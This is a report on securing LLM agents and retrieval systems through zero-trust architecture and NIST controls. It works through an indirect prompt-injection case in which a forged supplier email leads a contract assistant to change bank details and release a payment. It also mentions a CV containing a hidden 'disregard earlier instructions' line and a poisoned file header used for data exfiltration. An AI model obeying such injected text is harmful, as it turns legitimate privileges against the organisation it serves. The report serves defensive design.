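# Access control and monitoring of LLM agents and retrieval-augmented systems in security standards

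## Agents, retrieval and the documents that govern them

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, with limited human supervision. Companies now connect agents to private documents, mailboxes, customer records and payment systems. This gives software that follows instructions written in text permissions that only employees and conventional programs used to have. Standards bodies, governments and industry groups have published rules and advice on what agents may access, on whose authority they act, and how operators can trace and stop their actions. Much of this material applies ideas about computer access that are decades older than language models, and some of those ideas do not suit agents well.

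The terminology is still changing. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as AI "capable of autonomous actions". Newer NIST pages call them "SI agents". Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* attributes the change to an executive order of September 2026. The order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

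### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and computes a likely continuation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On its own, it changes nothing outside that text. To turn it into an agent, a developer first writes instructions that begin every prompt and state the system's job and limits. The developer then adds a description of each tool, giving its name, a sentence on what it does, and the arguments it takes.

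A tool call is a request in the model's output, written in an agreed format, such as the name of a payment tool with a supplier number and an amount. Ordinary software executes the request, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software reaches a limit on steps. The result of one action therefore becomes part of the text from which the model generates the next.

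*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats both reads and writes as actions that need permission, even though their consequences differ. It also cites a survey of public code repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to tools. The survey found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which act on other systems.

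Most agents also have some form of memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists four kinds: the current conversation, a store that lasts for one session, a long-term store, and learned patterns of tool use. The long-term store matters for security because a document that an agent reads today can affect an unrelated session weeks later.

### How retrieval works

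A model can draw on its training text and its prompt, but neither normally contains a firm's contracts. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages from a document store and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The system first splits the documents into passages and indexes them. A common method uses a second model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists and inserts the best few into the prompt. An agent can use this search as one of several tools.

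The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a May 2026 guide by six cyber security agencies from five countries, recommends retrieval to reduce plausible but false answers. It also warns that the organisational data in RAG systems makes agents attractive targets, as do users' prompts and the secret keys for connected services. Retrieval improves answers by giving the system access to more of the organisation's own material, which also makes the system a more attractive target.

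### The contract assistant

Suppose a firm builds a contract assistant. It searches 10,000 passages from the firm's contracts, reads email from suppliers, and can change suppliers' bank details and release payments. An accounts clerk, who is allowed to change bank details and release payments by hand, asks the assistant to check a supplier's invoice against the contract and pay it if they match.

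The assistant retrieves the passages on price and payment terms, which match the invoice. It then reads the supplier's latest email, which contains an instruction to change the bank details before paying. The model writes a tool call to change them, and the software executes it. A second tool call releases the payment to the new account. Nobody has stolen a password or broken into a server. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the email may not look odd.

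### Identity, permission and the confused deputy

A request to a computer system must pass two checks. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting a principal access to certain information. Its glossary defines a principal as the entity that receives permissions and is thus "the unit of accountability". Surapani and colleagues extend authorization from information to actions, so that it determines whether policy and delegated authority allow a particular request. Both checks succeed in the example, because the payment system authenticates the assistant, perhaps by an access token (a credential sent with each request), and the assistant has permission to change bank details.

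Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. The six agencies give two examples of systems that break it, a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the user who asks, and an email assistant with write access to any inbox. If the contract assistant's only job is to check invoices, the rule supports removing its permission to change bank details. If the job includes keeping supplier records up to date, the assistant needs that permission. Least privilege can then limit the damage to certain suppliers or to sums below a ceiling, but it can't rule the fraud out.

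This failure is known as the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. The article describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Staff had also given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid, and let the compiler overwrite the billing file.

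Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and could not state which one it was using for a given file. Checking file names inside the compiler could not solve this, because the billing file was not the only sensitive one and users sometimes had good reason to write to that directory. He favoured capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it, so that users can pass on only the access they have.

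A confused deputy, then, is a program with legitimate privileges that is led to use them for someone who lacks those privileges. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) writes the condition for agents as a pair of statements about R, the set of permitted pairings of a party with a resource:

$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R$ and $(s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R$

In its example, an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent has access, so it answers. Checking the request against the employee's own permissions would prevent this.

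The same test would not protect the contract assistant. The clerk and the assistant may both change bank details, so both pairings belong to R. Whoever wrote the email has no such permission, but the formula does not include that person. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) has a definition that fits this case better, in which injected content manipulates an agent with legitimate authority into serving an attacker's goal.

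### Instructions and data in one text

Access control usually relies on authenticated programs doing what their owners intend. This is reasonable for conventional software because programmers write the code, reviewers can read it, and the data it processes is not supposed to change its behavior. Hardy's compiler was an exception, caused by a design fault that engineers could find and repair.

In an agent, the developer's instructions, the clerk's request, the contract passages and the supplier's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a website form and the database executes it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which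 ensure that the database never interprets the submitted text as a command. David C argues that no equivalent separation between data and instructions exists inside a language model, where there is "only ever 'next token'".

His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. This attack is called indirect prompt injection because the model follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as an email or a retrieved document. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the system. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) adds that search results and tool responses can also carry indirect injections, and that an agent may pass a forged claim of authority on to other agents.

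Researchers are trying to restore the missing boundary between instructions and data. Some train models to prioritise instructions over instruction-like text in the data, some mark the data sections of the prompt, and some build detectors for prompt injection. David C accepts that these methods make attacks harder, but he doubts that any of them will prevent prompt injection in current models as reliably as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends focusing on fixed safeguards outside the model.

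He passes on a rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Under that rule, once the contract assistant opened the email, it could do only what the supplier could do, and suppliers cannot edit the firm's payment records. The fraud would fail, but the assistant also could not act on a genuine notice of a new account.

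According to Chu, developers should rank above operators, operators above users, and material from the environment last, but most implementations put tool outputs back into the prompt without marking how far to trust them. Chu traces every surveyed attack on the tool layer to this inversion of the ranking. The survey covers 116 papers, but only one person coded them, so the uniformity of the result deserves some caution.

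Surapani and colleagues conclude that a model's output is only a proposal. Other software must decide whether to allow it and then enforce that decision. Security architects call the components that do this the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. However, a tool call that changes a supplier's account number looks the same whether the email behind it was honest or forged. To tell the two apart, the software needs provenance, a record of where the account number came from, or a person who phones the supplier.

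### Documents ranked by force

Many documents cover how to secure such an assistant, and the consequences of ignoring them vary widely. Laws such as the EU's AI Act have the most force, since authorities can penalise those who breach them. Harmonised standards come next. These are European standards written at the European Commission's request, whose references the Commission publishes in the EU's Official Journal. Using them is voluntary, but a product that conforms to one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. EN 18031-1 has this status under the Radio Equipment Directive, but not every standard labelled "EN" does.

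A certifiable standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, has no legal force of its own, but an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it, and customers can insist on seeing the certificate. A control catalogue, such as NIST's Special Publication 800-53, lists safeguards from which organisations select. US federal agencies have to use it, while its use by private firms is generally voluntary. Software that departs from the mandatory clauses of a protocol specification, such as the Model Context Protocol's, may fail to connect with other software, but no authority penalises the departure.

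The remaining kinds of document are only advisory. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is agency guidance, and it ends with a disclaimer that the material is general and not legal advice, and that the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that releases payments plainly falls outside that advice, but the firm is still free to deploy it.

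A concept paper is weaker still, because the agency is only proposing work and asking for comments. NIST issued one on agent identity in February 2026 and received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update. A practice guide is due at the end of the project. Community lists, such as the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, are the weakest and collect the risks that practitioners consider most serious.

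Two parties can make any of these documents binding between themselves by writing it into a contract. Whether a document is binding has little to do with how closely it fits an agent. The six agencies count the immaturity of the relevant standards among the factors that make agents riskier.

### Four questions

The effect a document would have on the contract assistant depends on the answers to four questions. The same questions apply after an incident.

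1. Which threat belongs to which component? A stolen access token is a threat to the assistant's account, and the supplier's email is a threat to the model. A control that defeats the first can leave the second untouched.
2. Who is the agent, and what may it do? If the assistant works under the clerk's own login, the payment system cannot distinguish the clerk's decisions from the model's. If it has an identity of its own, someone still has to establish for whom it is acting and how much of that person's authority it holds.
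3. Where may data flow? An assistant that may read contracts and may also send email could send one supplier a competitor's prices without exceeding either permission. Surapani and colleagues list that combination of reading and sending as a threat in its own right.
4. What does the operator record, and what can it stop? The six agencies describe an invented but close parallel: an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, then alters contracts and approves payments with the agent's privileges. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action, and that delays detection. An entry that names only the contract assistant would likewise omit the email that prompted the change. A full record would help the investigators, but the firm keeps its money only if something holds the payment first.

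## Zero trust architecture: which threats its components can stop

Zero trust is an approach to security that does not trust a request just because it comes from inside the organisation's own network. Organisations traditionally put most of their defences at the edge of that network, so an employee who had logged in could reach a broad range of systems, and an intruder who got past the edge could move from one machine to the next. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by NIST as SP 800-207, described the alternative. Papers on AI agents still use its vocabulary.

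The document defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each access request, while assuming that attackers are already on the network. It compares the older arrangement to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint mingles in the boarding area and is trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoints closer to the resources they protect, which shrinks the area where people and programs are trusted without further checks. The Jericho Forum, a group that opposed relying on network edges for security, had already publicised the idea in 2004, and John Kindervag later coined the name at the research firm Forrester.

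SP 800-207 is a guideline that organisations outside government may use voluntarily. It describes an abstract model and several ways to build it, but gives no single deployment plan. It also acknowledges that an organisation may be unable to implement every principle in its purest form.

### The seven tenets

Rose and colleagues list seven tenets.

1. All data sources and computing services count as resources. For the contract assistant, these include the contract store, the mailbox and the payment system.
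2. The organisation secures all communication, whatever network carries it. A request from the office network has to meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. The organisation grants access to individual resources, one session at a time, with the least privilege that the task needs. Permission to read contracts does not open the payment system.
4. Access depends on a dynamic policy. The policy can consider the requester's identity, the application, the state of the device, past behaviour, and circumstances such as the time or a reported attack.
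5. The organisation monitors the security of all its devices and software. It may refuse connections from any that attackers have subverted or that have known vulnerabilities.
6. Checks on identity and permission come before access and continue during it. Policy can require a new check after a set time, when the requester asks for another resource or modifies one, or when its activity looks abnormal.
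7. The organisation collects as much information as possible about its devices, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve its policies.

The third tenet allows the requester to have been evaluated "sometime recently" instead of directly before a transaction. A gap of a few minutes rarely matters for a human user, but the contract assistant can read a hostile email in that time. The email can completely change the tool calls the assistant produces without changing its identity or software. The sixth tenet allows a new check when the assistant tries to modify a record, but checking the same identity and software again gives the same result.

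The tenets are also limited to work within an organisation or with its partners, because an organisation can't impose its internal policies on the general public. Whoever wrote the supplier's email is an outsider who never requests access. The assistant makes the request instead, as an insider with valid credentials.

### Policy engine, policy administrator and enforcement point

SP 800-207 calls any entity that requests access a subject. Subjects include people, applications and other non-human entities, so the contract assistant is one. The document often uses "agent" to mean a small program on an employee's laptop that sends access requests to the right checkpoint, so readers who search it for advice on AI agents will mostly find advice on laptop software.

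Three components handle a request. The policy engine decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access and logs the decision. The policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the path between subject and resource, and issues any credential the session needs. The engine and administrator together make up the policy decision point. The policy enforcement point sits on the path, where it forwards requests, monitors the connection and eventually ends it.

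The components exchange control messages on a channel that is logically separate from application data and that subjects cannot access directly. This helps with language models because an injected instruction can change the model's requests but not the rules for judging them. The protection is lost if someone gives the model a tool for editing those rules.

An enforcement point can't apply policy to anything that happens beyond it, so its placement matters. Rose and colleagues describe several options. A gateway can stand in front of each resource or a group of resources, such as a data centre. A portal can receive all requests without any software on the user's device. Approved applications can also run in sandboxes, which separate them from the rest of the machine, and the enforcement point refuses requests from anything outside the sandboxes.

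If the firm puts one gateway in front of its entire finance system, the gateway can only admit or block the contract assistant. It can't let the assistant read an invoice but stop it from changing an account number. To do that, the firm needs to enforce access at each operation in the payment system.

### The inputs to a decision

The policy engine draws on five kinds of input. The access request names the resource and may describe the software that made the request. A database of subjects holds their identities, attributes and privileges, and sometimes their past behaviour. A database of assets holds the known state of each device, which the engine compares with the device's observed state. Resource requirements set minimum conditions for access, such as multifactor authentication. Threat intelligence provides information about attacks and malicious software.

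Other systems produce this information. A diagnostics system checks for missing patches and unapproved components, an identity management system keeps the accounts, and a certificate system issues certificates to people and services. Activity logs and a security event system provide recent events, and a compliance system provides rules based on regulation. An organisation can add other sources. But none of the named sources records what text a language model has processed, or which document supplied the account number in a tool call.

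The trust algorithm is the process that turns these inputs into a decision. In a criteria-based version, the subject must meet every condition that the organisation has set for the resource. In a score-based version, the engine combines weighted values into a confidence level and compares it with a threshold. Rose and colleagues give no formula, but the simplest version would be a weighted sum:

$C = \sum_i w_i x_i$, with access granted if $C > \theta$

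Here $x_i$ is the value from input $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\theta$ is the threshold for the resource. Suppose the firm gives identity a weight of 0.4, the state of the software 0.3 and past behaviour 0.3, and sets a threshold of 0.8 for changes to bank details. The hijacked assistant has a valid credential (1), unmodified software (1) and nearly normal behaviour (0.9), so it scores 0.97 and passes. Different weights would not help, because a genuine email and a forged one lead to the same values of $x_i$ and therefore the same score.

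The algorithm can also be singular, which evaluates each request alone, or contextual, which takes the subject's recent history into account. For example, if a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day suddenly opens more than 100, a contextual algorithm may raise an alert. A singular algorithm may miss this because the employee has permission to open each record. The authors prefer contextual algorithms but accept that an organisation's existing components may not support them.

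A contextual algorithm would probably catch a contract assistant that changed fifty suppliers' bank details in an hour. A single change for one supplier, just before its invoice is due, is hard to distinguish from normal work. Some of the document's other warning signs are also less useful for software. A midnight login from an unfamiliar place is suspicious for an accountant, but an agent may run at midnight every day from the same server.

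### The bank-details request, step by step

Suppose the firm has built all of this, with an enforcement point directly in front of the operation that changes a supplier's bank details. The contract assistant has read the forged email, and the model has written the tool call.

1. The software around the model sends the call with the assistant's access token. The enforcement point holds it and forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
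2. The engine checks the token, which is valid and belongs to the assistant. The assistant's software is up to date and runs on an approved server.
3. The engine looks up permissions. The assistant may change bank details, and so may the clerk who gave it the task.
4. The engine compares the request with the assistant's history and finds nothing unusual. Threat intelligence has no warning about the server.
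5. The engine approves the request and logs its decision. The administrator opens the connection, the enforcement point lets the call through, and the payment system overwrites the account number.

The call that releases the payment passes in the same way, without any component malfunctioning. The result depends on whether the supplier really changed banks, but the inputs don't include that fact.

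The firm can add it through the requirements for the resource. Rose and colleagues want data custodians and the people responsible for the business process to write these requirements together. Finance staff could require every change of bank details to include confirmation from an employee who has phoned the supplier on a number already on file. They could also hold any payment to a new account until that confirmation exists. The policy engine would then refuse the forged change because the confirmation was missing, however convincing the email.

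This policy covers what is changing and what evidence supports the change, as well as who is asking. It works only if the assistant can't create the confirmation, because an attacker who can induce the model to change an account number can also induce it to tick a box marked "confirmed". The policy administrator can pause a session for reauthentication, but this can't replace the confirmation because the assistant would just prove its identity again.

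### What the threat chapter says about AI

SP 800-207 was published more than two years before ChatGPT, but it mentions attackers tricking AI into helping them. Its chapter on threats deals mainly with attacks on the architecture, such as an administrator changing the policy engine's rules, a flood of traffic blocking the policy administrator, or the theft of stored network records. The chapter's last section covers "non-person entities", meaning AI and other software that manages network security, sometimes in place of a human administrator.

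Rose and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to "induce or coerce" such software into performing a task that the attacker is not authorized to perform. The software may also face weaker authentication than a person, for instance an API key (a secret string that identifies a program) where an employee would need multifactor authentication. An attacker could also steal the software's credentials and impersonate it. When they wrote, how such software should authenticate itself was still an open issue.

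The first of these warnings describes a confused deputy, but it concerns software that helps run the security architecture. Applying it to an assistant that pays invoices is a later reader's inference. The passage recommends regular retuning to reduce false alarms and missed attacks, but it offers no specific way to stop attackers from inducing the software to act for them.

The chapter covers stolen credentials more thoroughly. Zero trust should keep a compromised account from reaching resources outside its permissions, and it makes it harder for an intruder to move through the network. A thief who has a human resources employee's credentials and device may still be able to open the employee database. A hijacked agent may likewise be able to misuse the access it has been given, although nobody has stolen its credentials.

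### Identities for workloads

NIST later published a supplement, SP 800-207A, for cloud-native applications, which often consist of many small services that call one another without any employee logging in. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the supplement's main additions as identities for workloads (running programs or services), measurements from the applications themselves, and detailed enforcement between services.

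Checking workload identity would help protect the contract assistant. The payment system could accept changes to bank details from the service that runs the assistant's payment tools but reject them from the assistant's document search service. A stolen token would be harder to use if the receiving service also checked which workload had sent it. But these checks can't distinguish honest instructions from injected ones, because the same program handles both under the same identity.

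### Threats mapped to components

The table below applies NIST's components to seven threats. The first six correspond to risks in the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a community list with entries on hijacked goals, abuse of identity and privilege, supply chains, poisoned memory and context, and insecure communication between agents. The seventh, unlogged actions, has no separate entry in that list. In the last column, "Published" means the named work connects the threat with the control or its limit. "Inferred" means the connection follows from the components' descriptions, but neither of the two works states it in this form.

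| Threat | Component that receives evidence | What it can decide | What its inputs do not show | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen agent credential | Enforcement point and policy engine | Refuse resources outside the account's permissions; require a new check if behaviour is unusual | Who is using the credential, if the request fits the normal pattern | Published: Rose and colleagues |
| Excessive privilege | Policy engine, from its access policies | Refuse whatever the policy does not allow | Whether the policy allows more than the job needs | Control published: Rose and colleagues; limit inferred |
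| Indirect prompt injection | Enforcement point, which receives the resulting tool call | Allow or refuse the call | Which text led the model to write it | Limit of identity checks published: Li and colleagues; component inferred |
| Poisoned document store | Enforcement point in front of the store | Refuse writes from accounts without permission | Whether an authorised writer added false or hostile text | Inferred |
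| Malicious tool | Diagnostics system and policy engine | Refuse connections involving unapproved or altered software | Whether an approved tool's output contains instructions | Software check published: Rose and colleagues; limit inferred |
| Compromised peer agent | Enforcement point between the agents | Refuse requests from agents without permission | Whether an authenticated agent is under an attacker's influence | Inferred |
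| Unlogged action | Activity logs and security event system | Supply evidence for later decisions and alerts | Anything that bypassed the enforcement point and left no other record | Inferred |

Zero trust works best against stolen credentials, because the policy engine receives the relevant information, such as permissions, devices and habits. It also limits the damage from excessive privilege once someone has corrected the policy. It is less effective against injection, poisoned documents, malicious tools and compromised peers, because the policy engine lacks the relevant information about the content of a text or message. Restricting who may write to a document store is worthwhile, but the organisation then depends on the honesty and care of everyone who has permission.

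The row on logging depends on Rose and colleagues' requirement that all business traffic pass through at least one enforcement point. If a developer gives an agent a tool that bypasses these points to reach a database, the policy engine neither makes nor logs a decision about that access. Rose and colleagues also acknowledge that encryption may prevent network tools from reading much of the traffic. The organisation can still collect its source, destination and other metadata.

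*Designing Prompt Injection-Resilient LLMs* (2026), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, describes a longer paper with a different mapping, which assigns threats and controls to five layers: data, model, application, infrastructure and integration with outside services. The threats include data poisoning, unauthorised access and stolen tokens. It also recommends separate identities for running the model, loading data and managing the database that holds the indexed passages. An assistant whose identity can only read the contract store can't plant text there for a later session, even when an attacker controls what it does.

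### The German-French principles

On 11 August 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the French cyber security agency ANSSI published a joint paper on zero trust for systems built on language models, according to ANSSI's list of publications, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*. BSI already had a general position on zero trust, which NKCS's *BSI Zero Trust position paper published* summarises as assuming a breach and giving every entity in the infrastructure minimal rights.

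Uniandes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, a catalogue entry under the joint paper's own title, names its six principles:

- authentication and authorisation
- input and output restrictions
- sandboxing
- monitoring, reporting and controlling
- threat intelligence
- awareness

The paper is written for system architects, operators and public authorities, and covers the application around the model. It describes each principle and gives risk scenarios and specific countermeasures for it, according to *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, a conference presentation by a BSI official (Kühn, 2025).

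Several of the principles have close counterparts in SP 800-207. Authentication and authorisation would give the contract assistant its own account and only the permissions it needs. Monitoring would record its tool calls and let someone intervene. Threat intelligence would provide reports of new attacks. Sandboxing is one of NIST's deployment options but a separate principle here. It would mean running the assistant where it can reach the contract store, the mailbox and the payment system, but nothing else on the firm's network.

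Restrictions on inputs and outputs go further than NIST's components because they apply to the text that enters and leaves the model. For example, the firm could filter incoming email for instructions and reject any tool call that lacks a known supplier number. Awareness among staff also helps, since a clerk who knows that an email can steer the assistant has reason to question an account change she did not request.

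ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), a short summary on the agency's website, picks out three recommendations: limit the system's access rights, make its decision-making transparent, and have people supervise critical decisions. Kühn calls blind trust in a model's outputs dangerous and advises against fully autonomous operation without human oversight. Human supervision could supply the information the policy engine lacked in the bank-details case, if the supervisor checks with the supplier. A clerk who sees only a summary of the change and a button to approve it has little more information than was available to the engine.

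The agencies warn that even with full adherence to the principles, "residual risks may remain", according to Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025), which mistakenly names the data protection authority CNIL as the French partner. The article also reports the agencies' view that users should not blindly trust the outputs or automated actions of a system that an indirect prompt injection may have compromised. BSI likewise says in its separate guide to such attacks that no single solution is bullet-proof, according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*.

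The principles are not mandatory and, according to Uniandes, prescribe no specific technologies. This lets organisations apply them to very different systems and should keep them from becoming outdated quickly, but it also makes them hard to audit. For example, one firm could restrict outputs by checking that an account number has the right number of digits, and another by confirming every new account with the supplier. Both could claim to follow the principle, but only the second firm's check would have stopped the fraud.

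### Whether zero trust is enough

Some advocates claim more for zero trust than the German and French agencies do. TechRadar's *Zero Trust* argues that an AI process under zero trust has no standing privileges, meaning permissions it holds all the time. The article concludes that a compromised prompt can't escalate into a data exposure, because other software checks each of the process's requests without relying on the model's reading of the prompt.

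Surapani and colleagues also recommend checking requests outside the model, which is sound advice, but these checks stop an attack only when the agent lacks permission for the harmful request. They stop an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries, if the system checks the employee's own rights. They don't protect the contract assistant, even if the firm removes its standing permission to change bank details and grants it only when a task calls for it. The assistant would then receive the permission while handling the invoice and the supplier's email, which is when the attacker needs it.

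The Cloud Security Alliance is more cautious about prevention and assumes that some injections will succeed. It wants systems to treat a model's output as untrusted input and, before the output triggers an action, to check its format, data types and limits and recheck authorisation. A forged change of bank details can pass all of these checks, because the new account number is well formed and the assistant is authorised. The alliance also says that even a perfect injection should leave the attacker without authority to access the data, but the attacker, who has no such authority, is using the assistant's. The alliance's option of having a person validate the output is more promising against this attack.

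Li and colleagues call checks on identity and context "necessary but insufficient" because an attacker can hijack a legitimate, correctly authenticated agent. They study high-performance computing, where many researchers share a cluster of machines and its storage, and an agent inherits all of its user's access. If the user works on three projects, an agent working on one can usually read the data of all three. An attacker might hide an instruction in the header of an astronomical image file, and the agent could then send data out through the encrypted connection to its own model provider. The login, file permissions and destination would all be valid.

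The proposed remedy is behavioural attestation. Attestation generally means producing signed evidence about the state of a system, and here the evidence concerns what the agent does. The proposed system, AEGIS, starts with a profile of permitted behaviour for each task. The profile covers the files the agent may read, the network addresses it may contact, how much it may send, the tools and computing resources it may use, and the projects and agents between which data may flow. A user can write the profile, choose a template, or have a language model derive it from the task description.

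A monitoring program on each machine records the agent's requests to the operating system and sends signed reports to a central verifier. The verifier compares them with the profile and orders a response based on the severity of the violation. It can slow the job down, withdraw access to files, suspend the job, or end it and revoke the agent's credentials. It also looks for cooperation between agents, and raises an alert if one agent writes to a shared location and another reads from it soon afterwards, even though each action looks harmless alone.

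In tests, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that its authors implemented. With checks once a second, the median delay was less than a second, and AEGIS raised no false alarms on the legitimate jobs they tried. The results are encouraging, but the authors chose both the attacks and the legitimate jobs. The profiles alone detected 75% of attacks. AEGIS reached 100% only by also looking for known attack patterns, a method the authors criticise in other defences because attackers can disguise those patterns.

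Attestation would protect the contract assistant from some attacks. If an injected email told it to send the firm's contracts to an unknown server, attestation would detect that it had broken the network rules in its profile. But the bank-details fraud uses a permitted tool on a permitted system, so it breaks no rules unless the profile also restricts which account numbers the assistant may enter. Stopping an agent after a second can prevent most of a large data theft, but a payment needs only one call, so it has to be checked before that call takes effect.

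Two other proposals place the control at the tool call. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs the data a system may reach, from action control, which governs what the system may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. Action control applies at the moment of action, so the book moves the enforcement point to the tool call. The book describes these terms as its own working vocabulary, not an established classification.

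*Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, argues that the functions available to a model should change with the data in its prompt. This resembles the rule David C passes on, but it removes particular tools. After opening an email from outside the firm, the contract assistant would lose its tool for changing bank details but could still pay the account already on file.

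An organisation could build this rule with NIST's components, because the fourth tenet allows policy to depend on any attribute it chooses. The policy engine would need a new input indicating whether the current prompt contains outside text. Only the software that assembles the prompt has that information, so it would have to label every passage, email and tool result by origin. It would also have to keep those labels when the assistant summarises a document or stores something in long-term memory. If a label is lost, the engine will treat the attacker's text as the organisation's own.

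## NIST's control catalogue and the unfinished overlays for agents

SP 800-207 describes where an organisation should make access decisions, but it leaves most individual safeguards to other documents. The main one in the United States is SP 800-53, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. It catalogues safeguards, called controls, for computer systems of every kind. NIST published the fifth revision in 2020 and has updated it since. The controls that matter most for agents predate that revision and don't mention language models.

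### How the catalogue works

SP 800-53 sorts its controls into 20 families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control and AU for audit and accountability. SI stands for system and information integrity and is unrelated to the "SI" that now replaces "AI" on NIST's web pages.

Each control begins with a statement of what the organisation or system must do, followed by a discussion with explanations and examples. Many statements contain blanks, called parameters. AU-2, for instance, requires an organisation to log the types of event it chooses. Enhancements strengthen a control and are numbered in brackets, so AC-3(2) is the second enhancement of AC-3.

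No organisation has to implement the whole catalogue. It first rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do: low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. The highest of the three ratings becomes the impact level of the system:

$\text{impact} = \max(C, I, A)$

A companion document, SP 800-53B, sets out a baseline of controls for each level. Suppose a federal agency ran the contract assistant and rated confidentiality moderate and availability low. The choice of baseline would then depend on integrity. The agency would start from the moderate baseline if it thought false bank details could do serious harm, and from the high baseline if it thought the harm could be severe.

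The agency then tailors the baseline by filling in the parameters, dropping controls that don't apply and adding others. An overlay is a set of such choices made in advance for one kind of system or situation, so that many organisations can reuse it. Any interested group can write one, according to Pillitteri and Vassilev's (2025) slides for a NIST webinar, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*.

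Federal agencies must use the catalogue because the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires them to protect their systems, and the FIPS 200 standard directs them to select controls from SP 800-53. National security systems follow separate rules. Agencies also write the controls into their own policies. The access control standards of the U.S. Department of Education (2023) follow the order of SP 800-53 and bind employees, contractors, external service providers and system users. A private firm that runs the contract assistant for that department could therefore have to follow the controls.

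Nine controls bear most directly on agents.

| Control | Lowest baseline that includes it | What the organisation fills in |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | Low | Nothing |
| AC-4, information flow enforcement | Moderate | Its policies on where information may go |
| AC-6, least privilege | Moderate | Nothing |
| IA-9, service identification and authentication | None | The services and applications to authenticate |
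| AU-2, event logging | Low | The types of event to log, and how often |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | High | The actions that need proof |
| AU-12, audit record generation | Low | The components that produce records, and who may adjust the logging |
| CM-7, least functionality | Low | The essential capabilities, and the functions to prohibit or restrict |
| SI-4, system monitoring | Low | The aims and methods of monitoring, and who receives the results |

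### Access and information flow: AC-3 and AC-4

AC-3 requires systems to enforce approved authorizations for access to information and resources. Its discussion, which STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces, applies this to "users or processes acting on behalf of users" and adds that individual applications and services can also enforce access. The payment system could therefore check each of the contract assistant's tool calls against the assistant's permissions.

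A spreadsheet program acts on its user's behalf in a simple sense, because it changes a cell when she types in it. The contract assistant also acts on the clerk's behalf when it changes the supplier's account number, although she never asked for that change. An assessor would still find AC-3 in place, because someone has approved the permission and the payment system enforces it.

The enhancement AC-3(2) would give the firm a better chance of stopping the fraud. It requires two authorised individuals to approve any action on a list the organisation sets. Since the approvers must be individuals, the assistant can't be one of them. NIST presents this as protection against insiders, and a hijacked agent resembles an insider. However, no baseline includes AC-3(2), so organisations have to think of adding it themselves.

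AC-4 controls where information may go, rather than who may read it. For example, the firm could forbid the assistant from putting text from one supplier's contract into an email to another supplier. An ordinary filter can enforce that rule as long as the text is recognisable. But the assistant might read a competitor's price and write that the recipient is "a fifth more expensive", which matches no passage in the contract store. Some enhancements of AC-4 rely on labels attached to the information, which help only if the labels stay attached when the model rewrites it.

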